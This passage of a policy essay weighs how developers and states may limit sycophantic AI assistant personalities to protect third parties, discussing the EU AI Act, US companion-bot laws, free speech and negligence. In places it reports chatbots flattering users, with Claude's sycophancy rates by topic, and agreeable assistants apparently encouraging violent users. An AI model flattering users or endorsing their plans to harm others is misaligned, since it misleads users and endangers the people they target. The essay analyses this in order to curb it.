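Competition might seem to resolve this worry. OpenAI gives wide latitude to businesses that build on its models, trusting that those with "overly restrictive rules" will be less competitive, and the same could be true of OpenAI. A user who can't get a partisan ChatGPT can try Grok, or download an *open-weight model*, one whose trained files anybody can run and alter, and write its instructions himself. He is then both developer and user, and only the law limits which personality he can choose.

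A limit protects fewer people when users can easily get around it. In an earlier example, a very agreeable setting led to six extra threats for every 10,000 angry users. If the developer withdraws it, but three of those six users find the same thing elsewhere and still make their threats, the withdrawal prevents only three threats. It may prevent even fewer, because a man with a grudge has more reason to look for a replacement than a widow who liked being cheered up. The developer could then remove most of the comfort the setting provided while preventing very little of the harm.

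A limit can help people who get into danger with the assistant they already use, even if a worse one is easy to download. Chail and Soelberg appear to be examples, since nothing in the published accounts suggests that they tried different products to find one that would approve of violence.

Switching to another assistant is also harder than it looks. An assistant may have stored two years of information about its user, while a rival starts with none. This makes a developer's limits more effective, but it also gives the developer more power over users who disagree with those limits. A company that defends its refusals by saying that users can go elsewhere should at least let them take the assistant's stored memories with them.

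A developer is responsible for its own product, whether or not its limits prevent harm overall. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz argues that a company should want its model not to cause harm even if open models catch up completely. Similarly, a garage owner who sells petrol to a man shouting that he will burn down his neighbour's house isn't excused because the man could have bought it across the road. The owner has good reason to refuse, even though the man may still buy petrol there and burn down the house.

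### What the public wants limited

A large developer could make its authority more acceptable by asking people what they want. Investing.com's *OpenAI revises Model Spec for enhanced AI behavior* reports that in OpenAI's pilot studies for the February 2025 version of the Model Spec, about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* reports that the participants weren't yet representative of wider opinion, but their answers led to some changes. OpenAI has since said it is investing in more public feedback of this kind, which it calls "collective alignment".

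An exercise like this can find a badly drafted rule, but it can't establish how many people would want developers to refuse to provide an always-agreeing confidant. *PRISM-X* provides slightly more relevant evidence. Its participants preferred personalisation based on their own requests or ratings, which suggests that people want to make the choice themselves, but doesn't show how much choice they think other people should have.

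Whether people support restricting a personality probably depends on whether they are thinking of their own assistant or someone else's. In a survey, Ann and Ben would each choose to keep their own agreeable assistant but restrict their neighbour's. A useful survey would ask the same people both questions, about specific personalities and conversations, and ask for their reasons. The reasons matter because a developer should ignore a nosy preference, however many people share it, but take even one person's fear of harm seriously.

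Majority opinion has a better claim to influence defaults. Some default has to exist, and anyone who dislikes the popular one can change it.

### Limits short of refusal

Developers can often protect third parties without refusing a personality. OpenAI's distinction between weak and firm defaults is useful here. If only a weak default kept an assistant from agreeing with everything its user said, it might start doing so because he seemed to enjoy it, or because its memory showed that he had resented every correction. With a firm default, he would have to ask. This helps people whose friends and relatives never wanted flattery, but not the neighbour of someone who asks for it.

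A minimum standard of accuracy would also protect that neighbour. Under OpenAI's February 2025 rules, ChatGPT should give the same factual answer however the user words the question, according to techyes' *OpenAI is rethinking how AI models handle controversial topics*. These rules fall short of a minimum standard because an explicit instruction can override truthfulness. A stricter rule would stop the assistant from sincerely asserting falsehoods about real people under any personality. A novelist could still have a lying narrator and a law student a one-sided brief, since neither would mistake the text for the truth. A landlord could keep his cheerful assistant, but it would tell him if he had no right to charge his tenant for a worn carpet.

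Even a strict minimum standard would miss many harms. The truthful chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' simulation misled people by choosing which facts to mention. If a man says that his sister has been taking their mother's money, the assistant cannot check whether this is true, but it can always truthfully say that it has heard only his side.

Limits could also apply only in risky conversations. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, reports that Claude was most sycophantic in conversations about spirituality, where 38 per cent showed sycophantic behaviour, and relationships, where 25 per cent did. Conversations about relationships matter more to the question of harm to others, because they almost always involve somebody who isn't present.

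Switching off the agreeable setting in all such conversations would be excessive, though, as many users only want sympathy after a bad date. The developer could match the limit to the danger. When a user complains about his brother, the assistant could ask how his brother would describe the argument. When he drafts a furious email, it could offer to keep it until the morning. It would stop taking his side altogether only if he described a plan to harm his brother. Answering the question about his brother would take the user a few seconds, and it would bring in the other person's view, which the agreeable replies in Cheng and colleagues' live chats mostly left out. Developers would still have to test whether the question leads to more apologies.

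Telling users that a setting is flattering them is honest, but it may not protect anybody else, since the warning banners in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment did not make people more willing to reconcile. If a limit applies only in some conversations, the assistant should also tell users when it stops taking their side and explain why. Otherwise they may read a guarded reply as the support they asked for. The explanation also lets users correct the assistant if it has misunderstood them, for example if they were only describing the plot of a film.

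Refusing a personality outright makes the most sense when it would run into these limits in almost every conversation. A simulated terrorist recruiter that stopped responding whenever a user showed interest could not play its role, so the developer may as well not offer it. But a user might talk to an always-agreeing confidant for months without mentioning a plan to hurt anyone. To refuse that personality altogether to protect third parties, a developer would need evidence that the milder limits often fail and that the resulting harm is serious.

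## Which personality choices a state may forbid

A user who wants a confidant that always agrees can try another company if OpenAI refuses to provide one. But if a state forbids that personality, every company operating there has to refuse it, and officials can fine those that don't.

### Why a state needs stronger reasons

Unlike a company that withdraws a preset, a state that bans one threatens people with penalties. That is compulsion in Mill's sense, so when the users are adults, only preventing harm to others can justify it. The state's mistakes are also harder to notice. If OpenAI refuses a personality and xAI offers it, researchers can compare the two companies' users, but if a state bans it for every company, they can't easily find out whether it would have hurt anyone.

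Governments also have an interest in what assistants agree with. Suppose a law forbids assistants to encourage "harmful beliefs about others", and a user says that the transport minister takes bribes. An official could use this law to stop the assistant from agreeing, even if the accusation is true. A company could also stop its assistant from agreeing, but it usually has less to gain from protecting the minister.

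Rules that protect people from harm can easily be mixed with rules that protect the state. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services that would have forbidden services that damage people's relationships with one another. That is unusually close to protecting a flatmate who loses a friend. The same list would have forbidden content that harmed the nation's honour or spread rumours that disturbed social order, which would have let the regulator protect ministers as well as flatmates.

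Still, a state can bind all companies to the same rule, which no single company can do. Goedecke, in *The case for regulating AI companions*, argues that companies selling to the general public earn more by flattering people, so a company that holds back loses users to one that doesn't. He compares them to builders who would skip safety steps if building codes didn't bind all of them. The evidence that companies compete this way is mixed, since Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant rise in sycophancy since 2024. Goedecke was writing about harm to users, but his argument is stronger for third parties, because a user who gets tired of flattery can switch to another assistant, while a company loses no customer by making the user's flatmate worse off.

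### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act is the clearest attempt to cover mediated harm. It has applied since February 2025, and companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* list four conditions that must all be met for the ban to apply.

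1. Somebody puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques are meant to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The result is significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or a reasonable likelihood of it.

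Ben's agreeable assistant told him that any reasonable neighbour would understand if he cut down Ann's hedge. The ban can apply to the developer because it put the assistant on the market. The Act places no duties on people who use an assistant privately, as Ben did, although this exemption doesn't cover crimes. A developer can't avoid the ban by releasing its model for free under an open licence.

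Nothing Ben's assistant did was subliminal, so the case would depend on manipulation or deception. The European Commission reads the Act as defining a manipulative technique as one designed, or objectively aiming, to influence someone in a way that undermines their free choice. No human has to intend this. A model can learn to manipulate because people reward manipulation in training, and users' ratings pushed GPT-4o towards flattery. But the ban doesn't cover incidental manipulation if the developer took appropriate precautions, or ordinary factual errors if the developer warned users and built in safeguards. A developer that had tested for flattery and tried to reduce it would therefore have a good defence, much stronger than that of a developer that had ignored its own testers.

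The effect on Ben's judgement must also be substantial. Authorities would normally ask how the average person in the affected group would react, but they can consider how a particular individual would react when the manipulation is personalised. That could matter for an assistant that remembers its user's grievances.

Ann is "another person", so her losses count. The European Commission counts property damage as physical harm, and considers how severe a harm is, how many people it affects and whether it is reversible. Damage to one hedge probably isn't severe enough, and the lack of an apology certainly isn't, but an attack would be. Its guidelines give the example of a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and so creates a risk that they will harm other people.

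The ban as first proposed covered only subliminal techniques, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The European Parliament had it extended to manipulation and deception, and to harm suffered by groups. The European Commission still wants authorities to read the ban narrowly, because violations interfere most with other people's freedoms and carry the largest fines. Under a narrow reading, a hardened opinion about a bus lane is very unlikely to qualify.

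Nobody yet knows how authorities will use the bans in the EU's AI Act. The enforcement rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's first review of the bans, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). The review concluded that companion chatbots that manipulate or exploit users in harmful ways may already be illegal, and that officials should keep watching the others. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues however that the Act's terms are too uncertain to show which companions they cover.

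The EU has added two bans that are much easier to apply. From 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, Article 5 also covers systems that create child abuse material, or intimate images of people without their consent. The output itself is harmful, so no one has to prove what the user came to believe.

### Whether a requested setting can manipulate

Ben asked for agreement, which makes it harder to call his assistant manipulative. The European Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion partly by whether people know about the influence and freely accept it. In its example, a language course may use subliminal techniques if it discloses them and the learner consents. By the same reasoning, a preset called "Always on your side" would normally be lawful if it came with a plain explanation of what it does.

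However, the European Commission's *Recital 29*, in the Act's preamble, extends manipulation to techniques that people know about but can't control or resist. Ibrahim and colleagues' warning banners didn't make people more willing to make up with others, but this doesn't show that sycophancy is such a technique, because a person who reads a warning and still agrees with the chatbot may still be able to disagree. The recital fits someone with a severe delusion or dependency much better than it fits an ordinary user who likes hearing that he is right.

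Consent means less if the developer hid what the user was consenting to, so a preset sold as "Honest feedback" that praises everything could well be deceptive. A forgotten instruction to "be supportive" falls somewhere between informed consent and deception.

This makes sense for protecting Ben, but it has an odd result for Ann. If he knowingly chose flattery, he probably wasn't manipulated, and his consent then removes her protection under the article, however much she loses. This is a reason not to rely on a law against manipulation to deal with spillovers.

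### What the law compares a setting with

The ban applies only if people make a decision they "would not have otherwise taken". Tappin points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines defines "otherwise". It could mean using no AI, using a different version of the same AI, or getting advice from somebody else. One passage in the guidelines hints at the first meaning, since it describes behaviour that would not have happened without exposure to the system, but the passage is only an example.

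The choice can decide a case. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the more sycophantic chatbot did nothing measurable to polarisation compared with no AI, but lost most of the ordinary chatbot's benefit. (Neither result would be a significant harm under the Act.)

An authority that wants to remove one preset should compare it with the remaining ones, while an authority that wants to take a whole assistant off the market needs to know what people would do without it. The Act's wording allows either comparison, so a company can't tell in advance which experiment would show that its product complies.

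### Whom the other laws protect

Most other rules protect users, especially children. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that run companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is AI when users might think otherwise, and to respond to signs of suicidal thinking. It adds protections for users the company knows are minors, including reminders to take a break. Anyone injured by a breach may sue, but someone other than the user would rarely be able to trace an injury to a missing reminder.

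New York's first companion law, in force since November 2025, also deals with self-harm and reminders that the companion isn't human. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that Hawaii's law is also in force and that nine more states' laws take effect in 2027. The common themes are disclosure, the safety of minors, help in a crisis and a ban on chatbots posing as licensed professionals. More laws may follow, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted nearly 100 state chatbot bills this year.

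The newest laws regulate personality more extensively. California's governor signed bills in September that include limits on children's chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). New York's governor signed S9051B on 28 October. According to Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, the law restricts twelve kinds of companion feature for under-18s, including flattery, simulated emotions, personal opinions and the use of what a child confided earlier. It can apply to general-purpose assistants, and companies must treat every user as a child until they establish that the user is an adult.

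This is close to a ban on certain personalities, although adults can still have them. It restricts warmth as well as sycophancy, since a companion can simulate affection without agreeing with the user. That may be reasonable for a lonely 12-year-old, since Mill's principle doesn't apply to children. But a 40-year-old who wants a flattering assistant may first have to prove his age to protect children, even though none are using his account.

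The EU's KIDS Act, proposed in September 2026, would similarly require assistants open to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", and would generally bar them from using what a child had told them in earlier conversations. In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) doubts that companies can predict when attachment will become dependency. He also notes that a chatbot can feel like a friend if it is consistently agreeable, and that this agreeableness can come from training, which the proposal doesn't expressly address.

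The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November, would protect adults too. It would forbid traders from running an online interface that is likely to manipulate consumers or materially distort their economic behaviour (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). That might cover a companion that pleads with its user not to cancel a subscription. The Act would do little for Ann, because she isn't the consumer. Neither proposal is law yet.

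American officials have also raised the danger to others. In December 2025, dozens of attorneys general, the chief legal officers of states and territories, wrote to the leading AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They cited murder as well as suicide and asked for safeguards such as independent audits. Their letter created no new duties, but they warned that companies might already be breaking state laws.

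### Whether an assistant's agreement is speech

In the United States, any law on what an assistant may say has to survive the First Amendment's protection of speech. The first important ruling on chatbots came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother's suit over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, but she didn't rule that it wasn't. She let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. She also allowed claims to proceed over defects in the app's design, as distinct from the ideas its characters expressed.

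The parties settled in January 2026, before an appeals court could consider the question. It has come up again in the Florida State University litigation, where a widow argues that free speech doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct.

If an assistant's output is speech, someone must be entitled to its protection. The developer can argue that it shapes the assistant's manner much as an editor shapes a newspaper. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social network's choices about which posts to show as the company's own expression. But the Court left open the case of a feed that only gives users what they seem to want. An assistant that always agrees resembles such a feed, because it would agree with a tenant who called landlords parasites and with a landlord who said the same of tenants, without the developer expressing either view. The developer's claim is stronger for a personality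 with opinions of its own.

The user's claim is stronger when he chooses an AI that agrees with him, because he wants to hear the reply and may have written the instruction that produced it. This matches the argument from Scanlon's early principle, which protected audiences and didn't depend on identifying a speaker.

A law against agreement might also be *viewpoint discrimination*, meaning that it penalises one side of an argument, which American courts almost never allow. The state might not be able to defend the law as neutral on the ground that it applies equally to tenants and landlords, because the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Matal v. Tam* (2017). The government had refused to register trademarks that disparaged people, and argued that this was fair because it protected every group. The Court held that the rule still discriminated, because it allowed praise and forbade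 insults. A rule that lets an assistant criticise its user but not endorse him seems to discriminate in a similar way, except that it forbids the favourable view.

If the courts treated a limit on how much an assistant may agree with users as a restriction on the content of speech, the state would need a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn law. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), California couldn't justify banning the sale of violent video games to children, because its studies showed at most a correlation between the games and aggression. The experiments on sycophancy are better in that they assigned people to assistants at random. But they measured willingness to apologise, and an effect on that isn't a compelling reason for a ban. New York's restriction on flattery could face the same difficulty, even though it protects minors.

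States have more power to restrict speech when violence is imminent. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), they may punish speech that is intended to produce imminent lawbreaking and is likely to do so. A human who urged the tenant to attack as he stood outside his landlord's door could be punished under this test. An assistant's reply might be just as dangerous, but it is unclear whose intention would count, because the developer presumably never wanted anyone attacked.

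### Making developers pay for harm

A state can instead leave every setting on the market and let injured people sue. The claim would usually be negligence, so a victim would have to show that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused her injury.

The main dispute in the Florida shooting case is about duty. OpenAI denies that it had a duty to warn, Law360 reports. American law doesn't generally require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime, but it makes exceptions for special relationships. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to somebody must take reasonable care to protect that person. An assistant isn't a therapist, and a duty to report users would require companies to read far more private conversations.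 A duty not to encourage an attack would be much less intrusive, because the developer would only have to take care with its own product.

Foreseeability matters to duty and to causation, and two older cases about entertainment show how much it can change the result. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered prizes to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers raced after him and forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The station was liable, although the teenagers were driving and it had only broadcast words. But in *James v. Meow Media* (2002), a federal appeal court dismissed claims against the makers of games and a film that a school gunman had enjoyed, holding that they couldn't have foreseen what he would do.

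A developer that sells a sarcastic preset is like the film-maker, but it is more like the radio station if its own tests show that a very agreeable setting urges angry users on. Unlike a film or a broadcast, an assistant receives messages from the person who may do the harm. If that person has named a victim and described a plan, and the system had no means of responding, the developer can hardly call the danger unforeseeable.

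Courts used to hold that a careless defendant wasn't liable for harm caused by someone else's later crime. Many now hold that the defendant can still be liable if the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless. This seems right. If a developer's fault lies in encouraging violent users, it shouldn't escape liability because a user was violent. The user is liable too, but may be dead or have no money.

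Causation is harder to prove. In the earlier example, a very agreeable assistant raised the number of threats from 20 to 26 for every 10,000 angry users. Six of the 26 victims were threatened because of the setting, but nobody can tell which six, so the chance that the setting caused any one victim's threat is 6 in 26, or 23 per cent. Civil courts normally require more than 50 per cent. On these figures alone, all 26 victims would lose, and the developer would pay nothing for the six threats the setting caused. The figures would be enough only if the number of threats more than doubled, to over 40.

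A victim can use chat logs to show that the assistant introduced the idea. A court could also make the developer pay 23 per cent of each victim's loss, and the total would equal the harm from six threats. Courts have occasionally divided liability this way among drug makers, but it is far from the normal rule.

European victims may find it easier to claim compensation. A new EU directive on defective products covers software and lets injured people claim without proving carelessness, even if they weren't using the product themselves. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims would still have to prove that the assistant was defective and that the defect caused their injury, although courts may presume either when the technical evidence is too difficult.

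### Three proposals

European courts test a restriction for *proportionality*. They ask whether it has a legitimate aim, whether it helps achieve that aim, whether something less restrictive would work as well, and whether its benefits outweigh its harms. Protecting third parties is clearly a legitimate aim, so which measures a state may use depends on the other three questions.

A ban on very agreeable settings does badly on all of them. It would help only if users then behaved better, and many could restore the setting with one written sentence or a downloaded model. To stop that, the state would have to regulate what people may type into an instruction box. A less restrictive rule would require assistants to stop taking a user's side once he describes a plan to harm a particular person. It would not affect the widow or the anxious employee. A complete ban might become proportionate if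 large trials showed that the narrower rule often failed and people were seriously hurt as a result, but no such evidence exists. The case for banning characters built to incite violence is stronger, because a narrower rule would leave almost nothing of them, though an American state would still have to satisfy the *Brandenburg* test.

An *accuracy floor* would legally require the minimum standard of accuracy that a developer might otherwise adopt voluntarily. A general version would be dangerous because it would make the state the judge of what is true. The state could begin by policing what assistants say about tenants' deposits and later police what they say about a minister's bribes. The rule would also fail to cover assistants that mislead by selecting true facts.

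A narrower floor could cover invented factual claims about identifiable private people. Defamation law already protects them somewhat, but perhaps not much. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement, and in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) a Georgia court rejected the host's defamation claim. It helped OpenAI that the journalist hadn't believed the statement and that the company had warned users about errors. Its defence would be weaker against a woman whose brother believed a similar invention and threw her out of the house. The state could also make developers test each preset and publish how often it agrees with false statements. The tests would need an agreed set of questions with uncontroversial answers, but no official list of truths.

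Liability restricts users least, at least in principle. It applies only after someone has been injured, and the developer can choose the cheapest way to prevent another injury. But victims can't sue unless they know an assistant was involved, and a payment can't undo a killing. Fear of lawsuits may also lead companies to withdraw harmless settings, since the developer pays for the injuries while users get most of the comfort. A state could reduce this risk by protecting developers that had tested their settings, published the results and made the assistant stop siding with users who described plans to harm someone. A developer should lose that protection if its records showed that these measures weren't working.
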